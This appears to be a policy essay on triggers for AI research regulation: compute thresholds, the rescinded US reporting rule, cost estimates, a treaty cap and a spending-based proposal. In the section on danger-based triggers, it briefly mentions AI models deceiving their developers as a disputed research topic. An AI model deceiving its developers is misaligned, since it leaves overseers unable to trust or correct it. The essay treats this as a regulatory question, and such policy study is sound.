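# Should duties on AI research attach to the activity or to the actor?

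## What can trigger a duty on AI research

Regulating AI research means placing legal duties on the people who build, train and test AI systems, even if their work never reaches a customer. Every such duty needs a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. An activity trigger attaches the duty to a kind of work. For example, anyone who trains a model above a given size has to report it, whether they are a technology company or a physics department. An actor trigger attaches the duty to a kind of organization, such as a company that spends more than a given amount. Policy writers often call this second approach entity-based regulation.

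The choice between activity and actor matters because expensive work and dangerous work do not always happen in the same organizations. A rule about large training runs covers a university that borrows a supercomputer for a few months, but misses a wealthy company whose riskiest project needs little computing. A rule about large companies covers that company and misses the university.

### How a model comes about

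A modern AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights by running the model over large amounts of data, which can take several months for the most advanced models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

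The total number of operations used to train a model is easy to confuse with a computer's speed. One Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated speed, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). American laws and bills usually set their threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take 10,000 of these chips about a year. The laws and bills that use this threshold define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than that many operations, and a frontier developer as a person or organization that has trained one or begun to. A "large" frontier developer must also exceed a threshold for revenue or spending.

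A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff put the model to work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a developer that uses a powerful model in-house to make money on the financial markets.

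A developer that releases its model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. One common alteration is fine-tuning, a further round of training on a chosen and usually much smaller set of data. Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the first large training run. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put it at around 1% of that run's compute, and at up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that everything after the first run takes 10 to 20% of the whole training budget.

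### Reporting, licensing and review

A reporting duty requires someone to tell an authority about, for example, a planned large training run, the results of safety tests or the theft of a model's weights. A licensing duty forbids anyone to take a certain step without the state's permission. Under a duty of prior review, a committee or agency examines an individual project before it begins and can approve, change or refuse it. Licences and reviews overlap, but a licence may cover its holder for years, while each project needs its own review.

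Duties on AI research apply at different times. A report can be useful at almost any time, though an incident report can only follow the incident. Notice of a training run gives officials time to prepare if it comes before the run starts, so the 2023 US executive order (since rescinded) asked companies about planned as well as ongoing development.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal from researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) distinguish a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy it widely, which resembles the approval of a new drug. They think deployment licences alone may not be enough if models become able to cause large-scale harm, because thieves can steal a model before its release, staff and paid testers are already using it by then, and some models never go on sale. Approval at the research stage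 has some precedents, though not many. In the United States, for example, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it. Anderljung and colleagues would still reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, partly because a clumsy regime could burden safety research.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suspect that much of the risk comes from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run and whether to release a model. A duty that first applies at release comes too late to affect the decision to train. Prior review restricts the timing most, because reviewers need a definite plan to read and the work must not have started. The trigger therefore has to be a fact that the researcher can know at the planning stage.

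### Actor, activity, model, purpose

The trigger for a duty on AI research can be who does the work, the work itself, the model it produces, or what the work is for. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating large AI developers rather than models or uses. For research, the activity should be considered as a separate trigger, because much research, such as testing, produces no new model and serves no customer.

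An actor trigger depends on revenue, headcount, research spending or legal form. A model trigger in the strict sense depends on the finished model, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Purpose often matters as a ground for exemption. A purpose exemption frees work from a duty because of its aim, such as scientific research, whoever does it. An exemption for universities is a rule about actors, so it would leave out a company doing pure science but could cover a university doing contract work. A hybrid trigger requires both a certain activity and a certain kind of actor, such as a training run above 10^26 operations by a company above a set revenue threshold. Any rule that depends on the actor also has to deal with dual-status actors, which are people or bodies that fall into two categories the law treats differently.

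Rules about "models above 10^26 FLOP" are in practice rules about the activity of training, though they look like model triggers. The figure describes how the weights were produced, nobody can reliably work it out from the weights alone, and the duty falls on whoever did the training. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, classify training compute as a development cost, separate from properties of the model such as test scores. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference (running a finished model). A company that only runs someone else's frontier model, however heavily, is therefore outside these regimes.

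The equivalence does not extend to later duties, which a law can attach to the release or security of a model that has crossed the threshold. For those duties, it matters which model is in question and whether an altered version still counts as the same one.

### The trigger and what follows from it

A trigger determines whom a law covers but not what they must do, and the duties can be much broader or narrower than the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a possible statute that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations. It would govern the whole developer, including its internal governance and its defences against sabotage by insiders. They prefer a trigger based on the company itself but call this one a sensible intermediate step.

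Much of the case for regulating companies concerns what a duty should require rather than what should trigger it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine a developer's information security, its internal deployments and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if no one outside the company ever uses it. Someone who accepts this argument could still want a training run to trigger the duty.

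Legislators seem to agree more easily on what duties should require than on what should trigger them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks up to June 2026, including six US state bills and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. All nine include duties for developers to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. They differ on who in the supply chain owes these duties and how large a model must be for the duties to apply.

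The same measure can also trigger lighter or heavier duties at different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates proposals for international AI agreements. One would forbid training above 10^24 operations and require licensing or monitoring above 10^22, while two others would set the ban at 10^27 and the lighter duty at 10^25. Even when a training run triggers the duty, the state has to decide what to license. Anderljung and colleagues note that it could license either the activity or the entity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the second approach, under which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems.

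### Three tests for a threshold

Risk is hard to measure directly, so many triggers rely on a threshold, which is a value of some measurable quantity above which scrutiny increases. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from the aim of the law and then ask three questions about any candidate quantity: how early anyone can know the figure (determination time), how difficult it is to measure and whether people agree on the method (measurability), and whether outsiders can check it (external verifiability). External verifiability guards against a familiar failure, in which the regulated company alone decides whether the law covers it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that met with widespread "null compliance" for that reason.

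Training compute does well on timing because developers can estimate it before training begins, if only to set a budget. Experts differ on how measurable it is. Bommasani and colleagues write that fairly authoritative methods exist. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method, but in 2024 they thought the details unimportant while the compute used in the largest runs was quadrupling every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned about the details, and ask whether the count should include operations spent on generating artificial training data, restarting a failed run, or trying a technique that didn't work. The answers matter a great deal to a developer just above the threshold, but hardly at all to one far above it.

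Firms that rent out computing power can see how much their customers use, so a developer's use could in principle be verified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the American, European and British approaches instead all rely on figures that developers report themselves.

Even an exact compute figure would be only a rough guide to danger. *Beyond Training* repeats a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold, which include fine-tuning a smaller model and using more compute at inference. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds and Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic, but both recommend compute as a first filter to pick out cases for closer scrutiny.

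Bommasani and colleagues do not apply the three tests to revenue, but it would fairly clearly pass them. A company knows last year's revenue before it plans this year's training, accountants have settled rules for measuring it, and auditors can check the books. Revenue is still a weak trigger because it indicates little about a company's AI work. A retailer trying out chatbots can have enormous revenue, while a laboratory funded by investors can have very little. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic thresholds of this kind.

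Evaluation results are the trigger most closely tied to the danger that worries lawmakers. Tests partway through training give some warning, but full results aren't available until the model exists, which is too late to trigger a requirement for a licence to train it. Evaluation results suit duties that apply at release much better. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat the tests, a clear advantage over compute. But there is still dispute over which tests to trust, and Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that if a bad result triggers legal duties, developers have a reason not to test.

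### Four test actors

Four invented actors make it possible to compare rules that differ in wording and country.

| Actor | Kind of body | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Firm with $800 million in yearly revenue | Spends $2 billion a year on AI research; has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations |
| Consortium B | University-led group, part-funded by a company | Trains a model with 1.2×10^26 operations on a public supercomputer and publishes its weights |
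| Evaluator C | Firm of 40 people | Tests other developers' models for cyber-attack ability with safeguards switched off; trains no models |
| Researcher D | Professor, half-time at a start-up | Uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune on virology data an open model that others trained with 4×10^25 |

Company A's model is well over the threshold of 10^26 operations. The company spends two and a half times what it earns, so a $1 billion threshold for company size would cover it if size were measured by research spending, but not by revenue.

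The first difficulty with Consortium B is deciding who owes the duty. The university leads, the company pays part of the bill, someone else may own the machine, and the consortium may have no accounts of its own that would show revenue. Consortium B is also so close to the threshold that a counting rule excluding a sixth of its operations, perhaps those from failed runs, would take it out of scope. A duty that starts after publication does little good here because nobody can recall published weights.

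Evaluator C uses no training compute, so no training threshold applies to it, and it is small by any measure. Yet its daily work is testing how well a model without safeguards can attack computers. Anderljung and colleagues want evaluations to be safe to perform, in sealed-off environments where necessary, which implies that a test can itself do harm. An exemption based on the purpose of safety research would free Evaluator C because its aim is good, even though the hazard comes from its method.

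Researcher D has dual status, since the same afternoon's work might belong to the university or to the start-up. The fine-tuning takes about as many operations as a single A100 chip performs in a year, one four-thousandth of what the original developers used. If a law counts all the compute used to make a model, Researcher D's version totals just over 4×10^25 operations, which is above a European threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. If it counts only the new work, Researcher D is far below both thresholds. Heim and Koessler accept that some models made with little compute could still pose significant risks. They would leave part of that problem to more specific laws, which for Researcher D would mean rules about biology.

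## The US reporting rule for large training runs, 2023 to 2025

The clearest example so far of a duty triggered by an activity in American AI policy was a requirement to report large training runs. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and the Commerce Department published a detailed draft rule in September 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the rule was final. The draft is still worth studying because any law on training runs has to settle the same questions, such as whether universities are covered and which operations count.

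### The order of October 2023

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require two kinds of report. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them, had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of large computing clusters, which are many chips wired together to work as one machine, had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

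The duty on models applied only to "companies", while the duty on clusters also covered individuals and any other organization. On a strict reading, the duty on models therefore had a hybrid trigger, which depended on both the activity and the actor.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its danger. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, its weights), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to. Nobody can confirm that last condition before training, so the order also set numerical conditions, which applied until Commerce chose its own:

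- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order gives no reason for the gap, but specialized biology models are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed them all.

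Another clause told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The duty to report would fall on the provider because the US government has little power over the foreign customer.

### Who and what the proposed rule covered

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, began with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as likely developers. Its draft rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have made that reporting a standing duty. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. BIS's stated reasons therefore include finding out whether military suppliers could get advanced models and whether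 the models were dangerous.

The duty applied to every "covered U.S. person", meaning any US citizen or permanent resident, any entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. BIS also defined "company" more broadly than usual, to include any organized group of people, whether or not it was for profit. The draft gives academic institutions and research centres as examples.

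It is slightly less clear whether the duty applied to individuals. The regulatory text includes them without qualification, but the explanatory notes tie "covered U.S. persons" to those subject to the order, and the order's duty on models named only companies. The doubt would have mattered little in practice, since hardly any individual could pay for a run of this size. By reading "company" so broadly, BIS had turned the order's hybrid trigger into something very close to a pure activity trigger, in which only the link to the United States still depended on who the actor was.

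The duty was triggered by conducting "any AI model training run" with more than 10^26 operations, or by acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second. BIS raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so a developer could no longer avoid the duty by splitting a cluster between two buildings joined by a fast enough link. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

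BIS said it intended the rule for dual-use foundation models, but the clause on training runs doesn't mention them, so a giant weather model would also have required a notice. This made the trigger easier to apply, because a developer could check one number without first deciding whether its model was dangerous.

The draft only partly explained how to count operations. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third makes two operations, and it defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. It didn't specify whether several runs on the same model add up. The 2023 order's threshold applied to the computing power used to train a model, whereas the draft's applied to the operations in a run. A model trained in two stages of 6×10^25 operations each would have exceeded the order's threshold but arguably not the draft's.

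### Notices and follow-up questions

A covered person had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing every reportable activity under way or planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.

The schedule usually gave officials some warning, but not always. A developer that decided in late April to begin training in May would not have to notify BIS until 15 July, when the run might be half finished. A duty to notify BIS a fixed number of days before starting would have ensured advance warning, but it would also have made developers wait.

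After receiving a notice, BIS would send questions, which the developer had 30 days to answer. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the developer had 14 days to correct it. BIS could also ask for clarification, which the developer had seven days to provide unless BIS granted an extension. The questions had to cover the order's topics (training plans, weights, security and red-teaming) and anything else bearing on a model's safety or on national security, but the draft said they "may not be limited to" these topics. Exceeding a single numerical threshold could therefore subject a developer to a broad inquiry, though nothing in the draft allowed BIS to delay or forbid a run.

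Anyone who had filed a notice and had nothing further to report had to confirm this every quarter for seven consecutive quarters. BIS would treat all the answers as confidential. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and thought that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology companies, were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend an average of about 330 hours a year.

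BIS asked for public comments on the schedule, the storage of data and the thresholds. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, responded for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, and objected to the use of computing thresholds. She summarizes the duty on models as one for "companies", which is how most readers would understand it. A university research office could easily have concluded from such a summary that the rule did not apply to it, and would have learned otherwise only from the definitions at the end of the draft.

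### What 10^26 operations cost

BIS could expect so few reports because the threshold was expensive to reach. The cost depends on a chip's speed, its hourly price, and its utilization, which is the share of its rated speed it achieves in practice. Utilization of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large training run, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

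An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training in 2023, is rated at about 9.9×10^14 operations per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilization, it performs about 4×10^14. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take one chip 2.5×10^11 seconds, or about 70 million hours (GPU-hours). At $2.50 an hour, the run costs about $175 million. The table repeats the calculation for an older and a newer chip. Rental prices vary widely between contracts, so the prices are round assumptions.

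| Chip and year | Rated operations per second | GPU-hours for 10^26 operations | Assumed price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2023 | 3.1×10^14 | 223 million | $2.00 | $450 million |
| H100, 2023 | 9.9×10^14 | 70 million | $4.00 | $280 million |
| H100, 2026 | 9.9×10^14 | 70 million | $2.50 | $175 million |
| B200, 2026 | 2.25×10^15 | 31 million | $4.00 | $125 million |

Every cost rises by a third at 30% utilization and falls by a fifth at 50%. The figures leave out salaries, data and the many smaller experiments before a large run. But the draft counted every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer that can train with 8-bit numbers could reach the threshold for roughly half the money.

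In 2023, reaching the threshold cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A university with 1,000 A100s would have needed 25 years to reach it. By 2026, 1,000 H100s would still need eight years, but a public supercomputer with 25,000 of them could finish in about four months. A well-funded start-up or a national research programme can now afford such a run, but an ordinary university department can't.

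The threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, was on a similar scale to the one for training runs. Reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, and a cluster that size would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Smaller clusters can do the same run more slowly, so a developer could have to report its training even if no one had to report the cluster.

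As chips improve, the largest training runs move further above any fixed threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* projects runs of 2×10^29 operations by 2030, which would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and be out of reach for any academic group or start-up. Such runs would be 2,000 times the American threshold of 10^26 operations. As the largest companies spend more, a rule set at that threshold becomes less specific to them and covers more mid-sized companies and public projects.

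### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Once a run has crossed the threshold, they think tests and risk assessments should determine which safeguards the developer needs, not the compute figure alone.

One argument for a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute before a run begins but often learn what the model can do only afterwards. A threshold also places the burden on organizations that can bear it, since filling in a form costs little compared with a run of $100 million or more.

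The argument is strongest for a reporting duty. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the developer loses some staff time and the government learns something about the industry. The same mistake would be much worse under a licensing rule, because a harmless project might wait months for permission. BIS's draft suits the argument in this respect, since crossing the threshold led only to questions.

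The threshold can also miss a dangerous model, an error that is harder to detect because nobody files a notice and BIS has no occasion to ask about the model. Better training methods make this more likely, because developers can get the same capability from fewer operations. That is a reason to lower the threshold, though cheaper chips are a reason to raise it if the aim is to keep the number of reports small. BIS expected that its planned threshold updates might limit how many organizations the rule covered, which suggests that it was thinking mainly of raising the thresholds. Some critics doubt that compute tracks risk well enough to be the trigger at all, which is one reason for proposals to regulate large developers instead.

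### After the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. The draft rule was not yet final in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and BIS never completed it, so the quarterly notices never began. Companies' only compulsory reports were their answers to the January 2024 survey, so nobody knows how well the trigger would have worked over several years.

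As of December 2026, no federal rule has replaced the reporting rule. The main federal measure on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars interpreting the section on the framework as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

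Its trigger also differs from Biden's. A model becomes "covered" if the director of the National Security Agency decides that it exceeds a threshold on a classified test of its cyber capabilities. This is strictly a model trigger, since neither training compute nor the developer's size matters. As with other triggers based on test results, a developer planning a run can't be sure in advance whether the model will be covered. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because it is classified.

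Developers may feel less free to refuse than the order implies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, and that a later one allowed 90 days. The government also helps choose which partners get early access, and an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this against companies in conflict with the administration. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the framework is complete, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that this left unclear which models the framework covers, and called it a "de facto" licensing system. That may fairly describe the pressure on developers, but the framework creates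 no legal duty to report a training run.

The measures of autumn 2026 don't create a reporting rule either. In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes these promises as voluntary. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have since pledged to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and that an oversight committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. An executive order signed on the same day as the accord replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order places no obligations on private parties.

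A reporting duty could still return. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a new federal task force whose reported charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. An incident, rather than a training run, would trigger this duty. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to be near the top of Congress's agenda in January 2027. OpenAI has proposed a mandatory government evaluation before release, although the evaluator could not block the model, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

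### A treaty that would cap training

Duties triggered by an activity can go well beyond reporting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* outlines a gradual path from notices to risk assessments before each frontier run, and perhaps eventually to prior approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, goes furthest. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which countries led by the United States and China would forbid large training runs.

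The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, whoever carried it out. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations, and allow new runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the American reporting threshold, and GPT-4's training exceeded it twentyfold. Based on the H100 figures for 2026, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.75 million, which many universities and start-ups could afford.

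To enforce the limits, states would track AI chips and monitor every cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations at 40% utilization, so clusters too small to be monitored could do little forbidden training. The treaty would still permit people to use existing models.

A cap on compute weakens as researchers find ways to train better models with fewer operations. MIRI's team therefore adds a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the part of the proposal most open to objection. Large clusters need buildings and power, but a few people running small experiments can develop a more efficient algorithm. To enforce the ban, states would have to monitor what researchers work on and publish, which would be very intrusive and might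 conflict with free-speech law in the United States. MIRI's team accepts that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

### The four test actors under the proposed rule

Suppose that BIS had completed its draft unchanged and that all four test actors are in the United States.

Company A would have to report its run of 3×10^26 operations regardless of its revenue. At 2026 H100 prices, that run costs about $525 million, roughly a quarter of the company's yearly spending on AI research. The rest of its research would not require a report by itself, but once the company had filed a notice, BIS could ask about any of that research that raised national security concerns. Company A would also have to report any cluster it owned above the threshold, but the draft leaves open whether renting one counts as "coming into possession".

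The draft also covers Consortium B because it defines companies to include academic institutions and other organized groups. The order itself refers only to "companies", so under it the university could have argued that it was exempt. The draft doesn't specify which member of a consortium should file, so the university and its corporate sponsor might each leave it to the other. The draft also arguably counts each run separately, which might take the consortium out of scope if some of its runs failed. Even if BIS received a proper notice, it could only ask how the consortium protects its weights, which the consortium intends to give away.

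Evaluator C would not have to report anything, because it trains no models and owns no large cluster. Some of its findings would still reach BIS, since its clients would have to report their models' red-team test results. BIS would learn that a model could break into computer systems, but might never learn how safely Evaluator C had run the test.

Researcher D would not have to report either. The draft covers individuals, so it does not matter whether the work belongs to the university or the start-up. But the fine-tuning uses only 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the general threshold, and costs about $17,500 at the same prices. It would probably fall outside the separate survey for biological models too. The fine-tuning alone uses a tenth of that survey's threshold of 10^23 operations. Including the original training would put the model far above that threshold, but biological data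 would then be only a tiny part of its training, and the lower threshold applies only to models trained mainly on such data.

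## The proposal to regulate large developers instead of models

Under the Commerce Department's draft rule, officials could not ask about a developer's safety practices until one of its training runs or clusters crossed a numerical threshold. In a paper that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue instead that a law on frontier AI should apply to organizations that spend very large sums on AI research, whatever the size of any one model. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

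Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal concerns rules meant to prevent harm from the most advanced general-purpose systems. They put the number of American firms building such systems at five to ten. They leave aside narrower systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and take no position on how strict the duties should be. The options they mention range from regular disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

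### Training compute as a weakening proxy

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a bad proxy, though they don't object to proxies in general, which the law uses all the time. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes much the same case for training compute as Heim and Koessler, that it tracks capability and spares small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could use "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, to predict roughly what a planned training run would produce. He also sees growing evidence that the period in which this works is ending.

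The main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever led the model to good answers. The longer o1 works, the better it does on many tasks, so some of its ability comes from inference compute, the operations used to run a model. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047, a Californian bill that used the 10^26 threshold and was vetoed that same month. They rely partly on a Microsoft paper that estimated o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, a figure they admit could be wrong. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

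A developer can also run hundreds of small models side by side on parts of one task. None of them would cross a compute threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that the whole system is safer than one large model.

Part of this objection depends on how the law counts training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the term to mean only the first large run, before reinforcement learning and other later training. A law can count the later stages too, and the Commerce Department's draft defined training to include fine-tuning. Suppose the later stages take 20% of the total, the top of the range of industry estimates that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite. A model that used 9×10^25 operations in its first run would then have used about 1.1×10^26 in total, which is over the American threshold. Counting all the training compute still wouldn't solve the problem of inference compute, or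 of training methods that get more capability out of each operation.

Later evidence supports the objection only in part. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because it had concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. A better model can evidently need less training compute than its predecessor even though the long-term trend is steeply upward. Brundage and colleagues use the compute of the first training run as their example of a proxy that went wrong, but *Beyond Training* still recommends compute thresholds as a way to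 identify potentially capable models at the training stage.

A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators, who have few technical experts, would then spend their time on models well behind the frontier. Updating the threshold helps with this. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, and proposes that a US federal centre write and update a definition based on capabilities. But if training compute predicts danger less and less well, regulators won't find a good compute threshold however often they update it.

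### What to count

Failed runs and synthetic data already make it hard to count the operations used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect worse difficulties from models that go on learning after release. If the operations used to serve customers count as training, the threshold will eventually cover many ordinary models. If they don't, the law has to separate learning from use in a model that learns while it is being used.

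Automated research raises a different problem, because a developer might use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model that stays below it. The second model could be more capable than the first, and it would fall below the threshold because of the first model's work. A legislator could extend coverage to any model that a covered model helped design, but would then have to decide what happens if human engineers did half the work, or if the second model helps design a third.

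Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that American states will answer these questions differently, so that the same model is covered in one state but not in another. Developers would also have a reason to arrange their training to stay under the threshold, and regulators might have to audit the training to find out whether the law applied.

A spending threshold avoids some of this, because money spent on failed runs and artificial data still counts as research spending. But if a model learns from its customers' requests, an accountant has to decide how much of the cost of serving them is research. A developer that designs its own chips may pay less per operation than one that rents, and a start-up may receive computing time from an investor in exchange for shares. Bommasani and colleagues prefer compute to monetary cost because cost is difficult to calibrate across developers. These accounting questions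 matter most for a company near the threshold, such as one that spends $950 million a year on research, and matter little for one that spends $10 billion.

### Risks that no single model carries

Some of the risks that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan have little to do with any model's size. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it build very powerful models. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish an internal check on its decisions. A law could in theory regulate dangerous algorithms directly, but describing them in a statute might reveal them.

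Other risks come from combining models. In one of the proposal's examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but testing each one separately would miss what they could do together.

If duties attach to models, the law also needs a rule for when a model counts as new. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, and nobody wants a full safety report after every small change. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a developer report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or runs. It would report separately on any major decision in between. The law would then not need to define where one model ends and the next begins.

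This is a strong case for duties that cover the whole developer, but a weaker one for the spending trigger, because a single large training run could trigger the same duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this when they discuss hybrid statutes. The spending trigger would also cover a large developer whose models all stay below the compute threshold, perhaps because it relies on small models and heavy inference.

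### Triggers based on danger or use

Even if compute is a poor stand-in for danger, Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is premature for a law to refer to the danger itself, such as a model's tendency to deceive its developers. Researchers disagree about what the early experiments on deception show, and dangerous tendencies are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

They also worry that such a trigger would reward developers for not testing. The public currently depends on developers' own tests for much of what it knows about these risks, so the law would discourage testing that the public needs.

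Developers have less incentive to skip their own tests if someone else also tests their models. Under the American executive order of June 2026, for example, the National Security Agency decides whether a model exceeds a classified cyber threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves cautiously allow for a trigger that would cover any developer whose system clearly shows a highly dangerous capability.

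The proposal rejects making rules on the uses of AI the main approach, because users can rarely detect a flaw that arose in training and because such rules burden far more people. It cites HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, which defined an AI system's "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment.

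### The $1 billion threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory wording defines covered research as any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of enabling them to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human or better. A "covered frontier developer" is an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They call the wording illustrative, and legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine several conditions.

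Despite the paper's title, the proposed trigger is close to a hybrid of actor and activity. A bank with a trillion dollars in assets is covered only if it does a certain kind of research, defined partly by the research's aim.

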